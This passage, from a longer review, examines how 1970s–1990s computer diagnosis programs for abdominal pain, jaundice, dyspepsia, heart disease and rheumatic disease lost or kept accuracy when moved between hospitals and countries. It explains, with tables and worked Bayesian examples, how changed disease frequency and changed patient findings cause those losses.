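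The results suggest that Sutton's programs did badly in Scotland because of the numbers in them, or the findings that staff entered, more than because of Bayes' formula. The same formula had beaten senior clinicians in Leeds, and it also did well in Edinburgh with other data. Researchers at CLRC, a machine-learning center at Royal Holloway, University of London, used records of 6,387 patients from the city's Western General Hospital to build a program for nine diseases. Its simple Bayes version was right for 74% of patients, compared with 76% for consultants and 65% for registrars. The program was built from the hospital's own patients, so this result is not evidence about transfer.

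The table below sets the transfers beside the original ward trial. A dash means that the accounts cited above give no figure.

| Test | Patients | Program's figures and users | Patients with non-specific pain | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds ward, 1971 | 304 | Leeds patients; registrars | 49% | 91.8% | 79.6% |
| Copenhagen, 1976 | — | Leeds patients | — | about 65% | — |
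| San Diego, 1978–79 | 133 | Leeds patients, with a changed disease list; trainee corpsmen | 53% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| US submarines, 1982–83 | 26 | Revised for submarine crews; corpsmen | 62% | 73% | 73% (corpsmen) |
| Eight British hospitals, published 1986 | 5,739 | 6,000 patients from 13 countries; junior doctors and research assistants | about 64% at three hospitals | 68.2% | 65.3% (larger group, with access to the program) |
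| Three Scottish hospitals, published 1989 | 6,962 | Leeds-type program | — | 48–59% | 65% |
| Same three hospitals | 6,962 | Amended program | — | 56–62% | 65% |
| One Scottish center, over 15 years | — | Leeds program | — | 78%, falling to 55% | steady, between those two figures |

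## Did programs for other diseases, or programs built on experts' rules, travel any better?

Some did. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers also moved programs for jaundice, indigestion, heart disease and rheumatic disease to new hospitals. Some programs seemed to lose little accuracy, while others were less than 50% accurate. The better results mostly came from programs that answered a broad question, or from patients whose disease was already well developed.

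### Jaundice in London and Stockholm

Jaundice is a yellowing of the skin and eyes caused by a build-up of the pigment bilirubin. Its many possible causes include viral hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and tumors that block the bile duct. In 1968 doctors in the liver unit at King's College Hospital, London, noticed that diagnosis wasn't getting easier even though they had more and more information about each patient. *The Diagnosis of Jaundice by the Computation of Probabilities* (Knill-Jones, 1975) traces the King's program to this observation. The program used Bayes' theorem, as the Leeds program did.

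Researchers tested the program in the liver unit and in four district hospitals (general hospitals serving a local area) and published the results in 1975. With 11 causes to choose from, it was right for 69% of patients in the liver unit and 62% in the district hospitals. But among patients whose final diagnosis was certain, the figures were 77% in the liver unit and 88% in the district hospitals.

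The reversal probably reflects which patients ended up with a definite diagnosis. Leaving out the doubtful cases raised the program's score by 26 points in the district hospitals but only eight in the liver unit. Even if the program was wrong about every doubtful case, such cases must have made up about 30% of the district patients and 10% of the liver unit patients to produce these rises. If it was right about half of them, the shares would be 68% and 30%.

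A district hospital has fewer specialized tests, so it is likely to reach certainty mainly in straightforward cases. A liver unit receives puzzling patients from other hospitals and can settle many of their diagnoses, so its certain cases would include more hard ones. If so, the 88% doesn't show that the program worked better in the district hospitals. The 62% may understate the program's accuracy, because a correct answer from the program counts as a mistake when the final diagnosis is wrong. The program's true loss of accuracy in the district hospitals may therefore have been smaller than the seven points between the two overall figures.

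The loss was larger in Sweden. Researchers collected up to 82 findings on each of 144 consecutive patients with jaundice at two Stockholm hospitals, and the program compared these with data from 319 patients at several London hospitals. It put only 49% of the Stockholm patients in the right one of 12 diagnostic groups. With 144 patients, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from the 62% in the district hospitals. The one extra diagnostic group wouldn't explain much of it either.

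Yet the program was 87% accurate at telling medical jaundice from surgical jaundice. Medical jaundice comes from liver disease or a problem with how the body handles bilirubin, while surgical jaundice comes from a blocked bile duct that an operation may relieve. The program also recognized every case of acute viral hepatitis. It did badly at telling malignant obstruction from benign, and one cause of malignant obstruction from another.

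### Why the broad distinction survived

Part of the explanation is how the scores are counted. If the program mistakes a tumor of the pancreas for a tumor of the bile duct, it gets the detailed diagnosis wrong but the broad one right, because it still correctly calls the jaundice surgical. About 71 of the 144 Stockholm patients got the right detailed diagnosis and about 125 the right broad one. If everyone with the right detailed diagnosis also had the right broad one, about 54 of the 73 detailed mistakes, or three-quarters, confused diseases in the same broad category.

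A two-way question is also easier to get right by luck. Giving every patient the more common of the two answers would be right at least half the time, so the program beat that rule by at most 37 points. Giving every patient the most common of 12 diagnoses would usually be right much less often. The 87% is still a good result, but the 38-point gap between the two scores exaggerates how much better the program was at the broad question.

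The other part of the explanation is the strength of the evidence. A blocked duct and an inflamed liver produce quite different findings, particularly in blood tests, whereas two tumors that block the same duct produce similar ones. In an invented example, a patient has three findings. At the home hospital, each is six times as common in surgical jaundice as in medical jaundice, but only 1.2 times as common with tumor A as with tumor B. At the new hospital, each of these likelihood ratios is a third lower, so 6 becomes 4 and 1.2 becomes 0.8.

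Starting from even odds, the program multiplies the figures from its home hospital and gets 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1, in favor of surgical jaundice. The correct odds at the new hospital are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, so the program overstates the odds but still favors the more likely diagnosis. Between the tumors, it gets 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7 to 1 in favor of tumor A, when the correct odds are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 2 to 1 in favor of tumor B. The home figures are too high by the same proportion in both cases, but the error changes only the choice between tumors.

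So a disease can also remain easy to recognize at a new hospital if its findings are distinctive enough, which may be why the program recognized viral hepatitis so well. This result calls for some caution, though, because hepatitis was more common among the London patients, which made the program's prior probability for it too high in Stockholm. A program with too high a prior probability for a disease will miss few cases of it, but may also diagnose it in patients who don't have it.

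Similarly, the submarine program in San Diego was better at deciding whether to evacuate a patient than at naming the disease. A surgeon, too, often needs the broad answer first. But an accuracy of 87% still means that about 19 of the 144 Stockholm patients were misclassified, and an unnecessary operation can be dangerous for someone whose liver is failing.

### Indigestion: Airedale, Bristol and Sweden

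The Leeds team had a separate program for dyspepsia, or persistent indigestion, which can be caused by an ulcer or stomach cancer but sometimes has no cause that doctors can find. The program used figures from 360 Leeds patients. Horrocks, Lambert and colleagues tested it at Airedale, 25 miles from Leeds, in *Transfer of computer-aided diagnosis of dyspepsia from one geographical area to another* (1976).

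The study included 165 unselected patients about to have an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a flexible tube. Staff interviewed them just before the procedure, so nobody could adjust the recorded symptoms to fit what the endoscopy found. The program correctly predicted 83% of the abnormalities that endoscopy revealed, including 19 of 22 stomach cancers. Horrocks and colleagues suggested that moving the program caused little loss of accuracy.

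This is some of the better evidence for a successful transfer, because the team planned the study in advance and endoscopy gave a fairly firm final diagnosis. But the 83% covers only patients in whom endoscopy found something. It doesn't include how often the program predicted an ulcer or cancer in someone with a normal stomach. False alarms of that kind had been the main problem with the abdominal pain program in San Diego.

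A retrospective test in Bristol, in southwest England, used figures from the same 360 Leeds patients. The program diagnosed 63 of 86 patients correctly (73.3%), and the researchers concluded that it could be used elsewhere without losing accuracy.

Eighty-six patients are too few to support that conclusion. A score of 63 out of 86 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 63 to 81%, so the study could have missed a loss of ten points or more. The Bristol score is ten points below the Airedale one, but that difference could easily be chance, and the two studies didn't count quite the same thing. Researchers would need roughly 265 patients at each hospital to reliably detect a real fall from 83 to 73%.

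The results for stomach cancer are more convincing. The program recognized 14 of the 18 cases and wrongly predicted cancer in three of the other 68 patients. It was therefore right about whether a patient had cancer for 79 of the 86 patients (92%), whereas a rule that nobody had cancer would have been right for 68 (79%). The Leeds figures were clearly useful in Bristol, but how useful is less clear, because with only 18 cancers the true recognition rate could be anywhere between about 55 and 91%.

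The Bristol patients were also unusual because more than a fifth had stomach cancer. The researchers hoped the program could select high-risk patients for further tests, and in their series 14 of its 17 cancer alarms were correct. If only one patient in 50 had cancer, about one alarm in four would be correct at the same error rates. That is much worse than in Bristol, but it could still be worthwhile if the next step is an endoscopy.

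A third test used a different program, which a team in Glasgow had built to question dyspepsia patients directly. It could collect up to 160 findings and calculate probabilities for ten diagnoses, using scores for how strongly each symptom pointed to each disease. Researchers carefully translated the questions into Swedish and used the program on 467 patients at a Swedish hospital, where it performed poorly with the British figures.

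Some findings were as useful for diagnosing peptic ulcer in Sweden as in Britain. They included smoking, being male, a family history of ulcers, pain that came in episodes and frequent night pain that food or antacids relieved. But the researchers could not reproduce the British diagnostic value of a number of other symptoms in the Swedish patients.

The Leeds developers attributed much of their program's performance loss to less experienced staff. Inexperienced interviewers can't explain the poor performance in Sweden, because there the computer asked every patient the questions directly, in the same words. The remaining explanations are the patients, their diseases, and what the questions meant to Swedish speakers, which may have changed despite careful translation.

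The two Leeds transfers stayed within England, whereas the Glasgow program crossed a language border, as the King's program did when it failed in Stockholm. The outcomes are hard to attribute to distance or language, because the Glasgow program also used different questions and a different scoring method from the Leeds one. In addition, the Leeds abdominal pain program did worst in Scotland, where language was unlikely to be the obstacle.

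### Heart disease: Cleveland figures in three countries

Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio had data on 303 patients who had undergone angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that shows whether they are narrowed. The Cleveland algorithm estimated the probability of narrowing from a patient's history and noninvasive tests. It used a discriminant function, a formula that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians fit all the weights together, which avoids the double counting of overlapping findings that can occur when a program assumes findings are independent.

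In *International application of a new probability algorithm* (1989), Detrano, Janosi and colleagues tested the algorithm on angiography patients in Budapest, in Long Beach, California, and in Zurich and Basel. They also ran CADENZA, a program that applied Bayes' theorem to figures from published medical studies, on the same patients. The table gives the average error in each program's estimated probability of disease.

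| Patients | Number | Share with coronary disease | Cleveland algorithm | CADENZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 425 | 38% | 10% too high | 16% too high |
| Long Beach | 200 | 75% | 5% too high | 11% too high |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 84% | 7% too low | 2% too high |

These errors look modest compared with the Leeds losses. If they are percentage points, the Cleveland algorithm gave average probabilities of about 48% in Budapest, 80% in Long Beach and 77% in Switzerland, correctly placing the Hungarian group well below the other two. Avoiding the independence assumption may have helped, since the Cleveland algorithm had smaller errors than CADENZA in Budapest and Long Beach. But CADENZA had the smaller error in Switzerland, and the two programs also took their figures from different sources, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the formula alone.

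The conditions were also favorable. Every patient had the same definitive test, so the final diagnosis was equally firm everywhere, and doctors in all three countries had already judged that each patient needed it. The question was broad, with only two possible answers. An average can also hide individual mistakes, because probabilities that are far too high for some patients cancel out those that are far too low for others.

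Detrano and colleagues concluded that probabilities from discriminant functions are reliable and clinically useful for patients with chest pain where disease is neither rare nor nearly universal. Their figures only partly support this. Of the three groups, Budapest had the share of disease closest to one-half, yet the Cleveland algorithm made its largest average error there. The algorithm classified modestly more Hungarian patients correctly than CADENZA did, and the two programs did about equally well on the other two groups. That makes it the better program but does not show that its probabilities are reliable. In Switzerland, a high share of correct classifications would be unremarkable, because calling every patient diseased would be right for 84% of them.

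### Rheumatology rules in Japan and the Netherlands

Rule-based programs might transfer better to new hospitals, because an expert's rule for recognizing a disease doesn't depend on how many patients with that disease came to one hospital in one year. AI/RHEUM, an American program for rheumatic diseases, stored specialists' criteria for each disease and reported its conclusions as "definite", "probable" or "possible".

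In *The AI/RHEUM knowledge-based computer consultant system in rheumatology*, Porter, Kingsland and colleagues (1988) tested the AI/RHEUM program with information that Japanese rheumatologists supplied on 59 patients with connective tissue diseases, a group that includes lupus. The program's diagnosis agreed fully or partly with theirs in 54 cases (92%). With so few patients, the true rate could be between about 82 and 96%, and counting partial agreement makes the score more generous than the accuracy figures for the Leeds program. Still, the move to a new country and language evidently did not ruin the program's performance.

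The Dutch test was much larger and more demanding. *Validation of the AI/RHEUM Knowledge Base with Data from Consecutive Rheumatological Outpatients* (1992) covered 1,570 patients in the order they came to a clinic. Rheumatologists agreed on the final diagnoses after 6 to 12 months of follow-up. On average, the program recognized 67% of the patients who had a given disease, but this ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the disease.

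The program considered 26 diseases and, on average, correctly ruled out each one in 98% of the patients who didn't have it. If it wrongly suggests each disease in about 2% of patients, it makes roughly one wrong suggestion for every two patients. Its stated confidence helped somewhat in telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The final diagnosis agreed with 78% of its "definite" conclusions, 65% of the "probable" ones and 33% of the "possible" ones.

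The Dutch study found the program less accurate than earlier tests on complex cases had suggested, and attributed this to early disease. Rheumatic diseases develop over months or years, and a patient with a few weeks of sore joints may not yet meet the criteria for any of them. The program did much better on the Japanese patients. A likely reason is that they had recognized connective tissue disease, while the Dutch series took everyone who came. Distance alone doesn't explain the difference, since both groups were far from where the program was developed. The Leeds program's accuracy dropped in a similar way between the ward and the emergency department.

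In the Dutch test, however, AI/RHEUM came close to the predictions rheumatologists made after a first examination, without follow-up. That makes it one of the few transferred programs that performed roughly as well as doctors seeing the same patients.

### Moving alert rules between hospital computers

AI/RHEUM depended on doctors to supply the findings. By the late 1980s, some hospitals had computers that read findings directly from the patient's electronic record and warned doctors of possible problems. Unlike diagnostic programs, these alert systems don't choose between diseases, but they can still show whether a rule itself can be transferred to a new hospital.

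Pryor and Hripcsak (1993), in *The arden syntax for medical logic modules*, report that copying medical logic to another institution had taken almost as much effort as developing it. Researchers at a 1989 conference therefore agreed to create a common language for rules, the Arden Syntax. The first version covered only rules that are useful on their own. Diagnostic programs, whose rules depend on one another, were harder to share this way, and it did not include them.

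One sample rule warns about an antibiotic combination that can lower the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It works in four steps:

1. The rule starts whenever the laboratory stores a new neutrophil count.
2. It fetches the last two counts from the past week and checks whether the patient is taking the antibiotic.
3. It tests whether the patient is taking the drug, the latest count is below 1,000 and the count is falling.
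4. If all three are true, it sends the doctor a warning.

The medical reasoning in steps three and four can move unchanged, but step two can't, because each hospital names its drugs and tests differently and stores them in different places. The Arden Syntax therefore keeps the requests for local data in a separate part of the rule, which the receiving hospital must translate by hand. If the hospital doesn't record a needed item, staff must calculate it from other items or change the rule.

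Columbia-Presbyterian in New York and LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City tried such an exchange, which Pryor and Hripcsak (1993) reported in *Sharing MLM's*. (An MLM, or medical logic module, is a single rule.) Staff had to rewrite the links to local records before the borrowed alert rules could run. The transfer problem in Copenhagen and Stockholm was different, because the program ran without difficulty but produced wrong answers.

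A rule that runs at a new hospital may still give warnings that aren't useful there. Each rule written in the Arden Syntax has a space for the name of the person responsible for checking it, and a hospital that shares a rule must leave the space blank so that the borrowing hospital has to take on that responsibility.

### HEPAR: rules that gave no answer

HEPAR was a Dutch rule-based program for about 80 diseases of the liver and bile ducts. Peter Lucas, a computer scientist, built it with the liver specialist Roelof Janssens over about 150 hours of meetings. Its first trial on real patients went badly. In *Refinement of the HEPAR Expert System*, Lucas (1994) traces many of the failures to two kinds of badly written rule.

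Some rules were too strict and described only the textbook case. The rule for primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease that slowly destroys small bile ducts in the liver, required the patient to be female. Most patients are women, but some are men, so Lucas added a rule that covered men and gave the diagnosis with less certainty. Other rules were too loose because the specialist had left something unsaid. The rule for polycystic liver disease didn't require that the patient have no fever, so it also applied to patients with infected cysts.

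Both mistakes matter for transfer, because specialists don't mention what is obvious at their own hospital. Lucas corrected the rules using data from 82 patients at Leiden University Hospital. Only about 180 of HEPAR's roughly 500 rules applied to any of these patients, and 72 of those applied just once. The other 320 or so still rested on the specialist's word and the medical literature. So although expert rules can be written without a great many patient records, checking them requires that many.

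After these corrections HEPAR gave the right final diagnosis for 86% of the Leiden patients, the wrong one for 10% and none for 4%. These figures overstate its accuracy because Lucas had used the same patients to adjust it. In *HEPAR*, Lucas, Segaar and Janssens (1989) evaluated the program on 94 jaundiced patients from a Rotterdam hospital. It gave a final diagnosis for 80% of them, and 80% of those diagnoses were correct, so 64% of the patients got the right diagnosis, 16% the wrong one and 20% none. The Rotterdam test used an unfinished version of the program, so the difference from Leiden isn't purely a transfer loss.

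HEPAR also did better on broad questions than on detailed ones, but only partly. It was right about whether the Rotterdam patients' jaundice came from the liver cells or a blocked duct in about 81% of cases, compared with 64% for the final diagnosis. But telling benign from malignant disease was as difficult as it had been in Stockholm. HEPAR reached no conclusion on that question for 35% of patients, although it was right in 92% of the cases where it did.

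The 1989 paper also found that HEPAR was not sensitive to missing information. The later Leiden figures support this only if one ignores the cases HEPAR left undiagnosed. When Lucas withheld the ultrasound results and specialized blood tests, correct final diagnoses fell from 86% to 49%. With only the interview and physical examination, they fell to 24%. Wrong diagnoses stayed at about 10% throughout, while the share of cases without a diagnosis rose from 4% to 66%. At a hospital that orders fewer tests, HEPAR would therefore mostly leave more patients undiagnosed, which is safer than misdiagnosing them but doesn't help the doctor.

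### Rules and probabilities on the same patients

Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel later made the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Their 2001 paper, *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems*, tested HEPAR against a program from Warsaw that used a Bayesian network. Such a network also uses probabilities, but its builders can specify which findings and diseases influence one another instead of assuming that all findings are independent.

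The team used 699 patients from Warsaw and 181 from the same Rotterdam hospital as before. The Rotterdam patients came from HEPAR's second evaluation, which Lucas and Janssens published in 1991. Because the two programs covered different diseases, the team compared them only on whether each patient had primary biliary cirrhosis. The network gave no conclusion unless a diagnosis reached a probability of 50%. The totals below are sums of the paper's results for patients with and without the disease.

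| Program | Patients | Right | Wrong | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPAR's rules | Rotterdam | 85% | 2% | 13% |
| HEPAR's rules | Warsaw | 37% | 4% | 59% |
| Network with Warsaw figures | Warsaw | 65% | 11% | 25% |
| Network with Warsaw figures | Rotterdam | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Network with Rotterdam figures | Rotterdam | 43% | 2% | 55% |
| Network with Rotterdam figures | Warsaw | 35% | 3% | 62% |

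HEPAR lost 48 points of accuracy between Rotterdam and Warsaw, but wrong answers accounted for hardly any of the loss. The network lost only 18 points in the opposite direction, from Warsaw to Rotterdam, but its share of wrong answers tripled. Nearly all of these errors were diagnoses of primary biliary cirrhosis in patients who didn't have it. A likely reason is that 40% of the Warsaw patients had the disease, compared with 8% in Rotterdam, so the network's starting probability for it was far too high.

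Whether a program gives no answer seems to depend on how likely its figures make each disease and on whether its builders allow it to give none. The last two rows of the table count against the simpler explanation that rules fail by giving no answer and probabilities by giving wrong ones. With figures from Rotterdam, where the disease was rare, the network was just as cautious in Warsaw as HEPAR was. A builder could also have added a threshold to the original Leeds program.

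Some of the losses probably came from how the researchers set up the comparison. To run both programs on both sets of patients, they had to restrict the exchanged data to 46 findings shared by the two hospitals, and they treated missing findings as absent. Onísko and colleagues attribute the programs' better results on their original data to the fuller information in it. Missing items are a particular problem for rules, since a single unrecorded test can stop a rule from applying. Only 15 Rotterdam patients had the disease, so one patient changes the recognition rate there by almost seven percentage points.

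This evidence is too limited to rank rule-based and statistical programs by how well they perform at new hospitals. The only comparison on the same patients covers one disease, and its result depends on whether a missing answer counts as badly as a wrong one. The other tests differ in disease, patients and scoring. Both kinds of program had mixed results. The rule-based AI/RHEUM did well in Japan and less well in the Netherlands, and Bayesian programs did well in Airedale but poorly in Stockholm. A fair test would involve building both kinds of program at one hospital, for the same diseases, and then running them at another on the same complete set of findings.

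## Why did different patients make the same program wrong?

A program based on Bayes' rule goes wrong at a new hospital if its prior or conditional probabilities don't fit the patients there. The prior probabilities don't fit when a disease is rarer or more common than at the home hospital. The conditional probabilities don't fit when patients with the same disease have different findings, for example because they come to the hospital sooner. A hospital can correct for a difference in how common a disease is with one multiplication, but this doesn't correct for different findings.

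### When a disease is rarer or more common

In the worked example, the program started from the Leeds odds of 0.57 to 1 and printed 92% for appendicitis in a patient with rebound tenderness and lost appetite. Suppose a new hospital has one patient with appendicitis for every ten with non-specific pain, but patients with each disease have each finding as often as in Leeds. The likelihood ratios of 6 and 3.5 are still right, so the correct odds are 1/10 × 6 × 3.5, or 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. The program still prints 92% because its starting odds come from Leeds.

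The correction is:

correct odds = printed odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Here the printed odds are about 12 to 1, and 12 × 0.1 ÷ 0.57 is about 2.1. With more than two diseases, the hospital multiplies each printed probability by that disease's new prior probability divided by its old one, then rescales the results to total 100%. Nobody has to re-enter the patient's findings. However, this method can't correct a probability that was rounded to zero, because multiplying zero still gives zero. The Leeds printout for the woman with the obstructed bowel gave six diseases a probability of .00.

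The new hospital also needs to estimate its own prior odds. If it got 1 to 10 by counting 110 patients, ten of whom had appendicitis, the true share with appendicitis could be from about 5 to 16%. The corrected probability for this patient could then be from about 53 to 80%.

The correction can be large, as it is between Warsaw and Rotterdam. Primary biliary cirrhosis affected 40% of the Warsaw patients but only 15 of the 181 (8%) in Rotterdam. Adjusting for this difference would multiply the network's odds for the disease by about 0.14, so a printed 80% would become about 35%. Any diagnosis of the disease printed at less than about 88% would fall below the 50% needed to count. This could have removed many of the false diagnoses in Rotterdam, although the missing findings there would still have caused errors.

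An outdated prior probability can also do harm that doesn't appear in the accuracy figure. With only the two findings in the worked example, the program puts appendicitis first whenever the patient has rebound tenderness. Among 1,100 patients at the new hospital, it would correctly diagnose appendicitis in 60 of the 100 who have it and wrongly diagnose it in 100 of the 1,000 with non-specific pain. Its accuracy would be 87%, compared with 79% for the Leeds mix of patients, because more patients have non-specific pain, which it recognizes best. But only 60 of its 160 diagnoses of appendicitis would be right (38%), compared with 77% in Leeds.

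After the correction, the program would put appendicitis first only for patients with both findings. Accuracy would rise to 93%, and 42 of its 62 diagnoses of appendicitis would be right. But it would miss 58 cases instead of 40, and a surgeon might think the higher accuracy doesn't justify missing more cases.

### How much of the loss could changed frequency explain?

If only the frequency of diseases changes, the program recognizes the same share of patients with each disease as before, because it gives the same answer to the same findings. In the example, it recognizes 60% of appendicitis cases and 90% of non-specific pain cases at both hospitals. Overall accuracy is an average of these rates, so it can't fall below the lowest one.

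On the Leeds ward in 1971, the program's lowest accuracy for any listed disease was 75%, for pancreatitis, which only eight patients had. Its accuracy for the two common diagnoses was 91% and 99%. No realistic mix of the seven diseases could have lowered its accuracy to 65% in Copenhagen. Some Copenhagen patients had diseases that weren't on the list, but probably too few to explain the rest of the fall. So the findings on Copenhagen patients' forms must have differed from those of Leeds patients with the same diagnosis.

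The San Diego results suggest the same explanation, because the program recognized both non-specific pain and appendicitis much less often there than in Leeds. But the Navy's new disease list and scoring rule also affected these rates, so the patients' findings may not explain the whole difference.

### When the same disease looks different

Suppose appendicitis is as common at the new hospital as in Leeds, but patients arrive some hours earlier, before the inflammation has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Only 30% of those with appendicitis have rebound tenderness, instead of 60%, and nothing else differs. The table compares the program's answers with the correct ones in this example and the previous one, where appendicitis was rarer.

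| Patient's findings | Program prints | Correct if appendicitis is rarer | Correct if patients arrive earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound tenderness and lost appetite | 92% | 68% | 86% |
| Rebound tenderness only | 56% | 18% | 39% |
| Lost appetite only | 47% | 13% | 61% |
| Neither | 9% | 2% | 14% |

At a hospital where appendicitis is rarer, every probability the program prints is too high, and the odds are wrong by the same factor in each row. If patients arrive earlier but appendicitis is as common as it was in Leeds, the probabilities are too high for patients with rebound tenderness and too low for those without it. No single multiplier can correct both errors, and correcting the prior odds would change nothing because it would multiply them by one.

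The program would now recognize only 30% of appendicitis cases, and its accuracy would fall from 79% to 68%. Correcting its conditional probabilities would raise accuracy to 76%. It can't recover the remaining three points, because rebound tenderness has become a weaker clue.

Early disease misleads doctors too. *Abdominal pain. An analysis of 1,000 consecutive cases in a University Hospital* (1976) reports that emergency room doctors at first missed 11 patients who later needed an operation. All had early appendicitis or small-bowel obstruction.

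Adjusting a program for a disease's overall frequency at the new hospital can introduce an error if the program already takes age into account, as many do. Suppose that at both hospitals half the patients under 50 have appendicitis, but only a tenth of the older ones do. The home hospital sees equal numbers of each group, and the new hospital sees four older patients for every younger one. Appendicitis is therefore less common at the new hospital, at 18% against 30%, but a 60-year-old's chance of having it is 10% at both. The program correctly gives 10%. Adjusting its odds for the lower overall frequency would wrongly reduce that to about 5%.

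The correction is therefore enough only if patients with a given disease at one hospital are like those at the other in every factor the program uses, including age.

A final diagnosis can also mean something different in an older group of patients. *Presentation of cancer to hospital as 'acute abdominal pain'* (de Dombal, Matharu and colleagues, 1980) reported a survey of 5,675 patients at five hospitals in England, Scotland and Denmark, of whom 106 turned out to have abdominal cancer. Among patients over 50 whose pain doctors had called non-specific, the risk of cancer was 10%. Most of the cancers had neither perforated nor caused an obstruction, so these patients may have lacked the signs that would have alerted a surgeon. A hospital with many older patients would therefore have more undetected cancer under the label "non-specific abdominal pain", which could change the findings that go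 with the label.

### Jaundice patients in London and Stockholm

The jaundice study that applied London figures in Stockholm, where the program put only 49% of patients in the right group, found both kinds of change. London had more patients with acute viral hepatitis, primary biliary cirrhosis and chronic active hepatitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the liver. Stockholm had more with alcoholic cirrhosis and Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition that slightly raises bilirubin. The program's prior probabilities were therefore too high for the first three diseases and too low for the other two. Correcting them would have been enough if nothing else had differed.

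The researchers then compared how often each finding occurred after adjusting for the different mix of diseases. Itching, for example, might be more common in London only because more patients there had primary biliary cirrhosis, which often causes it. A difference that remains after the adjustment suggests that patients with the same disease had different findings.

Several differences did remain:

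- The Stockholm patients were on average six years older.
- They entered the hospital sooner after their first symptom, by two weeks on average.
- Nausea, vomiting, loss of appetite, weight loss, itching, pale stools and dark urine were all more common among the London patients.

The shorter history could explain some of the missing symptoms, since weight loss, for example, takes time. Suppose that in London 70% of patients with a tumor blocking the bile duct had lost weight, compared with 30% of those with a gallstone blocking it. For a patient who has not lost weight, the program would multiply the odds of a tumor by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the Stockholm patients came in sooner, the shares there might be 40% and 20%, and the right multiplier would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The program would then treat the absence of weight loss as much stronger evidence against a tumor than it was.

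These percentages are invented, but this kind of error would fit the program's difficulty in telling malignant from benign obstruction. The error would be worse if several symptoms were missing for the same reason, because a program that assumes the symptoms are independent would multiply the errors together.

The researchers thought admission policy was an important reason the findings differed. A hospital that admits people with jaundice promptly for tests sees them before their symptoms have developed. It probably also sees more mild cases, which might be why Stockholm had more Gilbert's syndrome, since people with that condition seldom need hospital care. Referral could explain why primary biliary cirrhosis and chronic hepatitis were more common in London, if other hospitals had sent many of the patients there to a specialized liver unit. But the populations may have differed in how much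 they drank or how often they caught hepatitis, and it is hard to separate these causes from admission policy by comparing hospital patients.

The comparison also can't establish much about any one disease, because the 144 Stockholm patients fell into 12 diagnostic groups, an average of 12 patients in each. One could estimate the overall effect of disease frequency by running the program again with Stockholm's prior probabilities and London's conditional probabilities. Any improvement in accuracy would be the part of the loss caused by changed frequency, and most of the remaining loss would come from the changed findings.

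### How admission changes the findings

Admission policy affects both how common each disease is on the ward and how common each finding is among patients with the same disease. Doctors don't yet know the disease when they decide whom to admit, so they go by the findings. If they chose patients by disease alone, only the disease frequencies would change.

Suppose 1,000 patients with non-specific pain come to an emergency department and 40 of them (4%) have rebound tenderness. This sign worries the doctors, so they admit 35 of the 40 but only 315 of the other 960. On the ward, 35 of the 350 patients with non-specific pain then have rebound tenderness, or 10%, the figure in the worked example. Suppose also that the doctors admit everyone with appendicitis, and that 60% of those patients have the sign. The likelihood ratio of rebound tenderness is then 6 on the ward but 15 in the emergency department.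 A program using figures from the ward would give the sign too little weight in the emergency department, although the diseases are the same and only the admission decision separates the two groups.

Admission can also change the prior odds about as much as moving a program to another country. At Whipps Cross in London, the odds of non-specific pain were 2.5 times as high among arriving patients as among admitted ones. *Euricterus. A European database on icterus with emphasis on the Danish contribution* (1997) describes 8,032 patients with jaundice, 528 of them from four Danish centers. Alcoholic liver disease and cancers of the pancreas or bile ducts accounted for 49% of the Danish cases and 30% of those in the whole database, so the odds of having one of these conditions were about 2.2 times as high in Denmark as in the database overall.

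Even that difference may partly reflect which patients the four centers received. Segaar (1991), in *Decision support for the differential diagnosis of jaundice*, recorded how patients had reached the Dijkzigt hospital in Rotterdam and confirmed that many were secondary or tertiary referrals, sent by other doctors or hospitals for more specialized care. Segaar warned that diagnostic models often include features peculiar to local patients and may then do worse elsewhere.

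### Pancreatitis in Leeds and Copenhagen

*Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures* reprints Lea and Jones's suggestion that drinking habits changed how pancreatitis presented in Copenhagen. The suggestion is plausible because the two main causes of acute pancreatitis are gallstones and heavy drinking. Patients whose attacks come from drinking are more often men, tend to be younger and may have had previous attacks.

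Suppose men make up 40% of patients with gallstone pancreatitis and 80% of those with alcoholic pancreatitis. In a city where a fifth of cases are alcoholic, 48% of all pancreatitis patients are men. In a second city, where three-fifths of cases are alcoholic, 64% are men. The program has a single entry for pancreatitis, so a conditional probability for male sex taken from the first city would be wrong in the second, even though neither type of the disease has changed. If the program had separate entries for the two types, correcting the prior probability of each would have been enough. So whether a difference between hospitals affects the prior or the conditional probabilities depends partly on how finely the builders divided the diseases.

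The Danish jaundice figures only weakly support the suggestion about alcohol, because they come from about 20 years later and compare Denmark with many countries rather than with England alone. In any case, pancreatitis is unlikely to have caused much of the loss in Copenhagen. If the disease was as rare there as in Leeds, missing every case would have lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Changes in appendicitis or non-specific pain would have mattered far more. Lea and Jones write that the most common causes of abdominal pain presented differently in the two cities.

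### Did patients really differ from place to place?

De Dombal's group had reason to think that patients in different places were much alike. After moving the indigestion program from Leeds to Airedale, Horrocks and colleagues suggested that a program lost little accuracy in a new locality. A team in Leeds analyzed the World Organisation of Gastroenterology's international survey of abdominal pain, which by 1986 had accepted 10,320 cases from 26 centers in 17 countries. Pooling these patients to supply a program's probabilities makes most sense if a disease looks broadly similar in every country.

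The survey was a good test of this because more than 200 doctors followed a common protocol, used definitions they had received in advance and recorded about 98% of the items. These conditions should remove much of the variation in how doctors record findings, so any large differences that remained would more likely be differences between patients. The similar disease proportions in the Finnish study of acute abdominal pain also support the group's view.

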